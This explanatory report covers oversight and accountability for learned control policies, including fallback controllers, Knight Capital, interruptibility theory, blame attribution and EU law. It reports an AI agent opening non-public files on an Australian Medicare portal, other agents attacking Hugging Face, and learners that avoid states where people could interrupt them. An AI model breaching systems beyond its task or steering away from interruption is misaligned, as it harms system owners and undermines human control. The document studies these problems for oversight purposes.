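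### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping a circular saw makes it safe, but other systems can cause harm if their controller just stops. Bainbridge puts an aircraft in flight among the processes that an operator must stabilize instead of shutting down. A data centre has the same problem, since its servers go on producing heat after the cooling stops. For such systems, "stop" has to mean that a simpler, trusted fallback controller takes over from the policy.

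The fallback controller needs to be ready for several things:

- It must start from whatever state the policy leaves behind, including states it would never have reached itself. If the policy has been producing unusually cold water, a conventional controller might react by switching off several chillers at once.
- It needs current readings and a record of changes in progress, such as a chiller that began to start a minute ago.
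- It needs spare equipment that can respond in time. If every spare chiller is off and takes four minutes to start, the fallback controller can do nothing useful for four minutes.
- It must work without the parts that may have failed, such as the policy's sensors or its connection to the cloud.
- It must keep the plant safe for as long as people need to find the fault, and it shouldn't hand control back to the policy before they have.

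Engineers need to test the handover under difficult conditions, including halfway through a change and with a sensor missing, as well as when things are calm. They also need to watch the equipment for more than a few minutes afterwards, because it can take time to settle.

Some systems are much easier to stop safely. Nasdaq's M-ELO can switch to its fixed waiting time at any moment, because it doesn't control physical equipment that could keep moving or overheat.

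### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it couldn't stop its own software in time. Programmers had written every rule in the software, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The case is still relevant to learned policies because the people involved ran out of time for reasons that don't depend on how the software came to make its decisions.

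According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, a technician forgot to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting meant to activate the new code activated the old function. The function had originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and never retested the rest. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders for customer orders that were already complete, and in about 45 minutes 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

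Knight's staff had trouble with every part of the time budget:

- **Noticing.** From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff did see large positions building up on a monitoring screen. But the screen raised no alarms, didn't display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.
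- **Understanding.** The positions were collecting in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from.
- **Deciding.** Knight had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.
- **Acting.** In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too.

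Staff need permission to disconnect a system before investigating the fault. Knight's engineers could read every line of the program and still didn't find the fault in time. A learned policy may have no faulty line to find, so requiring staff to understand the fault before they stop the system would be even more dangerous.

An automatic limit would have been faster than any person. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm had net positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning. If these had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies.

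Even if Knight had disconnected after five minutes, it would still have held about $740 million in unwanted positions, assuming they built up at the same even pace. A trading firm's fallback therefore needs a plan for closing positions as well as a way to stop creating them.

### Interruptions can distort learning

If a policy keeps learning while it is in use, stopping it can also change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the owner shuts the robot down and carries it inside to keep it dry, so it earns nothing. An attempt to fetch a box is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which the owner did not intend.

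A policy can even learn to avoid situations where people can stop it. In another of their examples, the best course of action has a value of 2 if nobody interrupts, but it passes through a state where interruptions are possible. A course that avoids that state has a value of 1.8. If interruptions in that state are at least 50% likely, the value of the first course falls below 1.75. A learner that counts interruptions as part of the task will then choose the second course because its average value is higher, even if the learner has no desire to stay switched on.

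Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, however often people have interrupted it, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the policy:

π′(a|s) = θ · I(s) · π_stop(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

Here π is the learned policy and π_stop is the behaviour that people impose, such as standing still. I(s) is the strength, from 0 to 1, of the call for an interruption in state s, and θ is the probability that the system obeys a full-strength call.

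Whether the interruptions distort learning depends on the update rule. Q-learning corrects its estimates using the value of the best action in the next state. A close relative, Sarsa, uses the action that the system actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain assumptions. Sarsa isn't, but they report that a simple modification makes it so. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but an operator forces a stop that is worth 2. With a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.9, Q-learning still moves its estimate of the current action's value towards 9, while Sarsa moves its estimate towards 1.8. If operators step in half the time, Sarsa's estimate will hover around 5.4, and the policy may start to avoid a good action.

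The assumptions are demanding for a real plant:

- The number of states is finite, and the system can get from any state to any other. This rules out permanent damage, such as a wrecked compressor.
- The usual conditions for Q-learning to converge hold, including unlimited trials of every action in every state.
- The system must sometimes ignore interruptions, especially early on, so that it can explore enough. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the system would ignore one full-strength call in ten after 100 visits, and one in 100 after 10,000. No plant manager would accept an emergency stop like that.
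- The learner must treat the forced action as its own. If an operator cuts the power to a pump but the log records that the policy kept it running, Q-learning will link the bad result to the wrong action, and the distortion returns.

The theorem also applies to a table of values, not a neural network. It gives engineers a good reason to prefer some update rules over others, but it doesn't prove that any particular plant is safe. It also assumes that the system perceives its situation correctly. Aslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) added an adversary who can create a dangerous situation, and showed that designers must then trade off learning the best policy against being able to escape the danger.

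A frozen policy avoids these problems until its developers retrain it on operating records. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted periods from the records before retraining is also likely to introduce a bias. If operators usually stop the policy on hot nights, for example, the remaining data will contain few hot nights.

### Supervising limits and batches

Bainbridge thought a person can't check in real time that a computer is making its decisions correctly if the computer is faster and considers more factors. The person can only judge at a higher level whether the decisions are acceptable. She doubted even this, because if human judgement wasn't good enough to control the process, it is unclear how a person could tell which decisions to accept.

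A person can partly oversee such a policy by setting limits in advance and reviewing its actions in batches. Someone who doesn't know the best fan speed can still decide that a room must never exceed 27°C, and an automatic check (a shield) can enforce that limit at machine speed. The person can then review a day's or a week's actions, looking at how often the chillers started, how close the room came to its limit and how often the fallback controller took over. The person has hours rather than seconds to think about both tasks. A batch review can also reveal harms that build up over many actions, such as wear on a chiller.

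But reviewing random samples can miss a lot. If 3 of a day's 288 decisions are bad and a reviewer checks 20 at random, the reviewer has about a 19% chance of finding at least one. After ten such days, the chance is about 89%. That may be good enough for detecting slow wear, but it is no use against a single disastrous command. Reviewers should therefore also check the episodes that came closest to a limit.

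The more serious objection is that a batch review comes too late to stop any harm that the limits failed to prevent. People who are further from the individual actions also get less of the practice they need for an emergency, so an operator who only sets limits and reads weekly summaries will be even less ready to take over than one who watches a screen.

The case for limits and batches is strong when actions are fast, numerous and easy to reverse, because approving each one would be impossible or a formality. Individual approval still makes sense for actions that are rare, slow and hard to undo, such as shutting down a cooling loop, because an operator might face only one a week and have half an hour to think about it.

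## After harm, how is the cause found and the blame divided?

An investigator with complete records and a frozen policy can rerun an incident, change one action and see whether the harm still happens. This helps identify causes, but if there were several, dividing the blame between them requires another rule. Researchers have proved that no such rule can have every property that seems fair. The investigator also has to learn that something went wrong, which can take months if only the developer has the records.

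### What the records must contain

Suppose a server room overheated at 14:40 while a learned policy was running the cooling. To reconstruct what happened, the investigator needs several kinds of record:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs, exactly as the policy received them | Whether the policy acted badly or a sensor misled it |
| The action proposed and the action carried out | Whether the policy, a shield or a person chose the final setting |
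| Policy version, with its parameters | Which policy was running, especially if it was still learning |
| Random seeds or draws | Why a stochastic policy chose this action and not another |
| Overrides and alarms, with times and names | Who had a chance to step in |
| Limits in force, and who set them | Whether the action was allowed, and on whose authority |

A log that keeps only the final setting can't separate the policy's choice from the shield's correction.

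For an industrial plant, these records take little storage. A policy that reads 2,000 sensors 288 times a day takes in 576,000 numbers, which fit in a few megabytes. EU law will require high-risk AI systems to log some events, but an investigator may need more detail than that.

### Changing one action

The investigator first replays the incident with nothing changed. If the policy's action differs from the logged one, a record is missing or wrong. If the actions match, the investigator can change one action and ask what would have happened next.

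The answer also depends on how the plant would have responded. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe the plant's next state as

Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ)

Here S is the state, A is the controllers' actions, and U is everything left to chance, such as a gust of wind or a pump that sticks. The function g is deterministic. The investigator changes one action, keeps every U as it was during the incident, and recomputes what happens next.

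But nobody records U directly. Suppose the policy tried to start chiller A and it failed. Chiller A fails to start 10% of the time and chiller B 20%. If the failures are independent, B would have had an 80% chance of starting. If voltage drops stop both chillers and B is more sensitive to them, B would certainly have failed too. If A fails only on the coldest days and B only on the hottest, B would certainly have started. All three explanations fit the same failure rates, so we can't choose between them from statistics alone, and someone has to find out why A failed.

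In their experiments, Triantafyllou and colleagues chose a type of model that rules out one kind of implausible answer, but they warn that the choice of model can strongly affect claims about causes. An expert report based on a replay should therefore give the result under more than one plausible model.

Similar methods exist for software agents built on language models. These methods delete or replace one step, rerun the task from that point, and measure how much the result changes, according to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026).

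### When removing one cause changes nothing

Investigators who replay an incident usually apply the *but-for test*. Under this test, an action caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when two actions were each sufficient to cause the harm. If two controllers each send a command that shuts down the cooling, the room would be just as hot without either one of the commands, so neither command counts as a cause.

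The best-known repair, by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, lets the investigator hold some other events fixed while testing an action. But this can go wrong when one party reacts to another. In a standard example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because she has seen the antidote go in. The victim survives. If the investigator holds the poisoning fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though the assassin would not have added the poison without it.

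The same mistake is easy to make with controllers. A policy might run the fans slowly only because a second controller has already started a spare chiller. An investigator who removes the chiller but keeps the slow fans is studying an incident that could never have happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a definition of cause that must account for the information each agent had when it acted. They tested older definitions on simulations of the card game Goofspiel. In most games with 12 actions in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition violated this requirement for at least two actions. The largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility after correcting such problems was between 50% and 112%, depending on how responsibility was calculated.

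### Dividing a loss between two controllers

When several agents contribute to a loss, someone may want to know how much of it is due to each. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) starts from the gap between the average return the agents achieved and the best they could have achieved together. For any group S of agents, the saving Δ(S) is how much the average return would have improved if the members of S had acted as well as possible while the other agents behaved as they did.

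One way to divide the gap is the *Shapley value*, from game theory. With n agents, the blame of agent i is

βᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. In words, correct the agents one at a time, note how much each correction adds, and average over every possible order.

Suppose controllers A and B together waste €10,000 a year. Correcting A alone would save €2,000, correcting B alone €4,000, and correcting both the full €10,000. In thousands of euros:

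| Order of correction | Saving added by A | Saving added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 8 |
| B, then A | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

Controller A bears 4 of the 10 and controller B bears 6. Correcting A alone and correcting B alone account for a total of 6. The other 4 appear only when both controllers improve, and the Shapley value splits them equally, 2 to each.

### Which fair-sounding properties conflict?

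Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of dividing blame can satisfy all four of these requirements:

- *Efficiency*: the blame adds up to the whole avoidable loss.
- *Symmetry*: agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- *Invariance*: an agent gets no blame if correcting it would never help, whoever else improved.
- *Performance monotonicity*: an agent doesn't get more blame for switching to a policy that does at least as well, given what the others are doing.

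The Shapley value satisfies the first three but not the last. Suppose B finds a way to work around A's mistakes, which cuts the waste from 10 to 9.5. The workaround suits only the faulty A, so correcting A alone would now save nothing. Correcting B alone would save 3.5, and correcting both would save 9.5. B's blame rises from 6 to ½ × 3.5 + ½ × 9.5 = 6.5, even though B reduced the waste.

This matters for oversight because a supervisor's job includes working around another controller's mistakes. In one of the paper's simulations, one agent steers and a second can override it, but overriding incurs a penalty. Under the Shapley value, the second agent did not minimise its blame by preparing for the first agent's real behaviour. A company that based bonuses on Shapley blame could therefore discourage good supervision.

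Two other methods avoid this problem to different extents. *Marginal contribution* blames each agent for what it could have saved alone. *Average participation*, which the researchers invented, takes every group in turn and splits its possible saving equally among the members whose correction could ever matter, then averages over the groups. In the original example:

| Method | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
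| Shapley value | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Marginal contribution | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Average participation | 2.33 | 3 | 5.33 |

Marginal contribution fully satisfies performance monotonicity, but the blame it assigns can add up to more or less than the loss. If either of two controllers alone could have prevented a loss of 10, each is assigned 10, for a total of 20. If the loss could have been prevented only by both changing together, neither is assigned any. Average participation never assigns more than the whole loss, but it leaves part unassigned and satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity. The Shapley value is probably the best of the three for splitting a repair bill, because the whole bill has to be paid and only the Shapley value always assigns the whole loss. Marginal contribution or average participation would be better for deciding which controller to reward for improving.

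All these figures also assume that the investigator knows the agents' policies. When Triantafyllou and colleagues used estimates instead, the simplest approach usually assigned an agent too much blame. They propose a rule that uncertainty about the policies must never increase any agent's blame. The rule is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Its drawback is that more of the loss goes unassigned as the uncertainty grows.

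Later work applies the Shapley value to the probability of a particular outcome. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine two automated vehicles approaching a snowy junction. If the first brakes, it still fails to stop 20% of the time, and the second fails 60% of the time. They crash only if neither stops. Neither brakes, and they crash. Even if both had braked, there would have been a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance of a crash, so only 0.88 is left to divide. The first vehicle gets

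½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

and the second gets 0.24. The first bears more because its braking was more likely to help.

That is reasonable if the snow determines how well each vehicle stops, but less so if a manufacturer's choice of brakes does. With brakes as bad as the second vehicle's, the first vehicle's blame would be only 0.32. An investigator should therefore count the choice of brakes as a decision too, or a manufacturer could reduce its vehicle's blame by fitting worse ones.

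### Responsibility when one decision follows another

The Shapley value gives degrees of blame. Other work uses a strict definition to decide whether anyone is responsible at all. Under this definition, an agent is responsible for a harm only if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did, and sometimes no agent had one.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use the example of clemency for a prisoner on death row. In many US states, a board and then the governor must both support it. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused. So if the prisoner is innocent and is executed, neither the board nor the governor is responsible for the death in this sense.

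Suppose a plant's chiller starts only if the policy proposes it and an operator approves. If the policy never makes the proposal, the operator has nothing to approve, and the policy couldn't have ensured the start by itself. A human approval step can therefore create a gap in responsibility, even though companies usually add the step to make someone answerable.

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) ask who was responsible for such a gap. If the policy had proposed starting the chiller, the operator could have guaranteed the start and would have been responsible for refusing. The policy could therefore have ensured that someone was responsible, which makes it *second-order responsible*. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents act once each, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier actions, someone is always responsible at some order up to n.

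This result is useful to designers but has limits. A policy can't be held accountable, and the researchers suggest passing the responsibility of artificial agents to their owners and manufacturers. Each agent in the theorem also acts only once, whereas real controllers act thousands of times. Even in this simple setting, checking a design for gaps is provably hard in general, so a fast method that works for every large system is unlikely. It is also hard to check for the opposite problem, in which several agents are responsible and each blames the others. The definition also doesn't settle whether anyone deserves moral blame.

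### Did the policy act as if it meant to?

Courts and accident investigators often distinguish between causing a harm and intending it. A learned policy may not intend anything, but its behaviour can still be more or less similar to that of a policy built to cause the harm. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis (Cano Córdoba, 2025), proposes measuring this similarity after the event with two quantities, *agency* and an *intention quotient*.

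A simplified version needs three probabilities. Suppose a policy that was trying to overheat the server room would have had a 90% chance of success, one trying to prevent it would have left a 10% chance, and the real policy's behaviour gave 80%. Agency is the range that was open to the policy, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The intention quotient is the policy's position within that range:

(0.8 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.875

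This policy behaved much like one that aimed to overheat the room. But if a power cut had put the range between 85% and 90%, a policy at 89% would have nearly the same quotient, 0.8, with an agency of only 0.05. The quotient would then be weak evidence, because the policy could hardly have changed anything. The thesis also analyzes similar counterfactual situations, which give the investigator more evidence than a single incident would.

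A high quotient doesn't show whether the policy aimed at the harm or caused it as a side effect. The racing boat that circled a lagoon for points also kept crashing, and it might score high for "intending" to crash even though its reward contained nothing about crashes. The measure is probably most useful for ruling out intention, because a low quotient when the policy had plenty of choice is good evidence that it wasn't pursuing the harm.

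### Audita: an audit that the accused can check

Every method so far takes the log as given. After an accident, however, the equipment maker, the software supplier and the plant's owner all have reasons to dispute it, and one of them probably wrote it. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system that combines a tamper-evident log with causal analysis:

1. Each message between controllers carries its author, its content, the earlier messages it responds to, the effect its author expects, and a digital signature.
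2. At regular intervals, a recorder publishes a short code computed from all the recent messages and the previous code. Anyone who later alters a message will no longer get the same code.
3. After a harm, the software traces the messages that led to it. It drops any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
4. It grades the remaining causes from 0 to 1. A single decisive command gets 1, and two commands that were each sufficient get ½. These are degrees of responsibility, so they needn't add up to 1.
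5. It reruns the incident without each supposed cause, and reports only those whose removal lowers the risk.
6. For each party, it reports whether there was a duty, whether the party broke it, whether that made a difference, and what harm followed.

The last step lets it report that someone broke a rule but that the breach changed nothing. Du and Chen intend the report as evidence for insurers, regulators and courts, who would still decide liability.

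Audita was first tested on teams of language models solving school maths problems, with faults added deliberately. In 138 of 145 failures, the model that made the mistake shared responsibility with the one that should have caught it. Audita's error, the total difference between its grades and the correct ones, was 0.16 to 0.17. The error was 0.59 for a language model that just read the log and named a culprit, and 0.22 for the Shapley value. However, the Shapley value did better than Audita on the smallest model tested.

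The second test used simulated robot incidents modelled on 42 public accident records. Audita graded every type of incident perfectly. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed no one, while the language-model judges blamed someone every time, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer. An attacker who forged entries in an unsigned log could frame an innocent party in all 450 trials, but forged entries had no effect on the signed log.

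Audita's perfect score shows that the software applies its theory of responsibility correctly, since the correct answers came from the same theory. It doesn't show that a judge would agree with the theory. The verdicts also depend on which duties someone has registered in advance. When Du and Chen kept the facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. On 184 old logs that it couldn't rerun, Audita identified the responsible agent 41% of the time, no better than the language-model judges.

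The guarantees rest on three assumptions, which fit learned policies unevenly:

- *The system can be rerun exactly.* A frozen policy with saved seeds meets this more easily than an online learner does, but the plant itself still needs a simulator.
- *All influence between the parties passes through the recorded messages.* Two cooling controllers can affect each other through the room's temperature, and two pricing policies through the market, without sending any message. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination off the record, Audita lost sight of some responsibility but blamed nobody wrongly.
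- *Nobody steals the signing keys.* A dishonest insider with a valid key can still make an innocent party a real cause of harm. This worked in all 600 trials, but Audita never found the innocent party culpable, because that party had broken no duty.

Audita also needs a harm that happens at a definite moment, so it can't handle a policy that slowly wears out a chiller. Its computing time doubles with each additional suspect message and passes one second at about eight messages. It has been tested only on simulations and language models, not on a real plant. The signed log would be the easiest part for companies to adopt now, since it would be useful whichever theory of blame they preferred.

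### Twelve weeks before anyone was told

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how the party that holds the records can delay everyone else's inquiries. OpenAI had asked an agent, a language model trained partly by reinforcement learning, to research public spending on medicine. On 18 June the agent opened non-public files on a portal that holds aggregate statistics for researchers from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had obtained health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

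The main dates, from the government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and from later reports, are:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
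| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | The government tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

OpenAI didn't notice what its own agent had done for about eight of the twelve weeks before the email. It found the incident only during a review of past runs, which it began after other agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July. The delay of about four weeks between that discovery and the email is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian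 inquiry*. He apologized and said OpenAI had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information.

The agency did not learn of the breach from its own records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected it. Once the breach was known, government staff took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

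Someone had to read the logs as well as keep them. By October OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. It had also begun to monitor training runs in real time. Kwon said the monitoring had allowed the company to report a later incident to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

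On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that a bill planned for 2027 will require AI companies to report such incidents and allow a new regulator to impose penalties. The government will also consider changes to criminal law. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders still can't check the official account of the cause. The documents behind the timeline became public only on 23 November, after a senator requested them.

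OpenAI has explained itself and apologized but has not faced a penalty. Australia's federal police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

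## What does the law require, and who is liable?

In the EU, a learned policy that runs infrastructure will have to meet special duties only if it counts as a safety component, and many policies that only save energy probably won't count as one. Trading policies fall under older rules on testing, limits and emergency cancellation, which apply to any trading algorithm, learned or not. If a policy causes harm, an injured person has the easiest claim. Companies with broken equipment and investors with trading losses mostly have to rely on a contract or prove that someone was at fault.

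Regulatory duties and liability for harm don't always coincide. A regulator can fine a company for keeping no logs even if nothing went wrong, and a manufacturer may owe compensation even though it broke no rule. The two are connected mainly through evidence. A court may find it easier to blame a product that didn't meet the safety rules, and the logs that the rules require may decide the case.

### When is a policy a safety component?

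The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on *providers*, which develop a system, or have it developed, and market it under their own name, and on *deployers*, which use it. The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, that needs an independent safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because it has a use the Act lists in one of eight areas. One area covers the running of digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but it includes only systems used as safety components.

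*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the EU's definition of that term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

It is unclear whether this definition covers a cooling policy. The policy's purpose is to save electricity, which suggests that it is an optimisation system. Such systems are excluded, with an exception that mentions only health and safety. But if the policy fails, the servers may overheat, and the new definition covers dangers to property. A policy that could wreck a chiller without hurting anyone may therefore be covered or excluded, depending on which provision a court gives priority.

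The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) offer some help, but they aren't binding and date from May, before the EU adopted the new definition. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarizes the draft's conditions for infrastructure. The system must be a safety component, it must be used in a listed kind of infrastructure, and a government must have designated the deployer as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same policy could therefore be high-risk in one data centre but not in another.

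The European Commission also published examples:

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes | It directly protects people and the building |
| Watches traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Measures pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
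| Analyses traffic flow but changes nothing itself | No | It only provides information |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Forecasts imbalances on an electricity grid | No | There is no direct link to harm |

None of these examples is a cooling controller. The traffic lights example suggests that a system that acts on its own is more likely to count than one that gives advice. The pipeline example suggests that a policy with an independent shield and fallback controller is less likely to, because those would still protect the plant if the policy failed. I think a typical cooling policy with such protection would not be high-risk, but a policy whose failure could release toxic refrigerant into an occupied room probably would be.

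This gives companies a legal reason to keep their safety systems separate from the policy, which is good engineering. But if a safety system consists entirely of rules that people wrote, it probably isn't an AI system under the Act. A plant could then be run by a learned policy and still have no high-risk AI system.

A distillation column like the one at Yokkaichi isn't among the listed kinds of infrastructure, so in Europe it would count only through the product rules. For machinery, the 2026 amendment moved most requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements there.

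### What must a high-risk policy have?

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document it, and assess it before marketing it. For infrastructure uses, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body. Four of the provider's duties directly concern learned policies.

The system must record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks, monitor its performance after release and notice significant changes (Article 12). Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That would usually be long enough to investigate an explosion, but it may be too short for a policy that slowly wears out a chiller. The Act also does not explicitly require the logs to include the random draws or exact parameters that an investigator would need to replay a decision.

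People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it runs (Article 14). The provider must design it so that supervisors can understand its limits, notice odd behaviour, override it and stop it safely, as far as is appropriate for the risk. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated control of infrastructure, and suitable oversight measures can include built-in limits that the system can't override. A company could therefore comply without approving each action, but whether its supervisors could step in before harm occurs depends on time, practice and attention.

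If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also deal with *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs become the inputs for later learning (Article 15). Suppose a cooling policy rarely uses its third chiller because of a few bad early results. Its new training data will contain almost nothing about that chiller, so further training may never correct the mistake. The provider could test the chiller regularly or check the data for gaps. This clause doesn't apply to a frozen policy. If people change their behaviour in response to a frozen policy, the provider would have to deal with that under its general duties on risk and monitoring.

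A policy that continues to learn must be assessed again if it undergoes a *substantial modification*, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count (Article 43). For example, a provider might document that the policy will adjust its energy predictions every night while its permitted temperature range stays fixed. Learning within that plan needs no new assessment, but the policy would need one if it later began to control the fire dampers.

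That line is much harder to draw for behaviour that nobody planned in detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently meet the Act's requirements. The paper mainly covers programs built on language models, but its reasoning applies at least as well to an online learner, because a provider that can't trace a change can't show that the change stayed within its plan. The paper also notes that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance on systems whose behaviour changes during use.

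A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk policy becomes its provider and takes over the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. This could help a plant that retrains a supplier's policy on its own data. But a supplier of a system that is not high-risk can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn it into a high-risk one, and suppliers will presumably do so routinely.

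The amendment also reflects the need for assessors with special knowledge of this technology. Its list of codes for assessment bodies includes a category for AI systems "that learn from their environment".

### When do these duties start?

The original date for the listed high-risk uses was 2 August 2026. The EU postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with later updates, the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. The main dates for learned policies are:

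| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses, including infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the matching rules for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems in use before the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit by then, it can keep selling others of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. EU lawmakers did not specify in the amendment whether retraining counts as a change to a policy's design. If it doesn't count, a supplier could market a policy in November 2027 and retrain it for years without meeting the new duties. Retraining can greatly change a network's behavior without changing its architecture, so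 a change in design seems a poor test of whether the rules should apply.

### Can people demand an explanation?

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right covers every listed area except critical infrastructure, so a family whose heating failed because of a policy's decision can't use it to get an explanation from the heating company.

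Trading isn't among the listed uses. The law firm William Fry's note *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* names the eight areas, and the closest is access to essential private and public services, which covers checks on a person's creditworthiness. A policy that decides whether someone gets a loan can therefore be high-risk, but a policy that trades shares isn't unless it falls under another heading, even if it sells €500 million of them in an afternoon.

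### Rules for trading algorithms

EU financial law regulates trading policies more directly. Article 17 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, known as MiFID II, covers any trading in which an algorithm decides things such as the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human involvement. A 2017 regulation, usually called RTS 6, contains the details. Investment firms must:

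- test an algorithm before use, in an environment separate from live trading, and show that it won't behave in an unintended way or contribute to disorderly markets;
- have a person whom senior management has chosen approve each new algorithm and each substantial update;
- begin with cautious limits on the number of shares, orders and markets;
- block orders that exceed limits on price, value, volume or number of messages;
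- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event;
- be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange if necessary;
- review and validate their systems every year.

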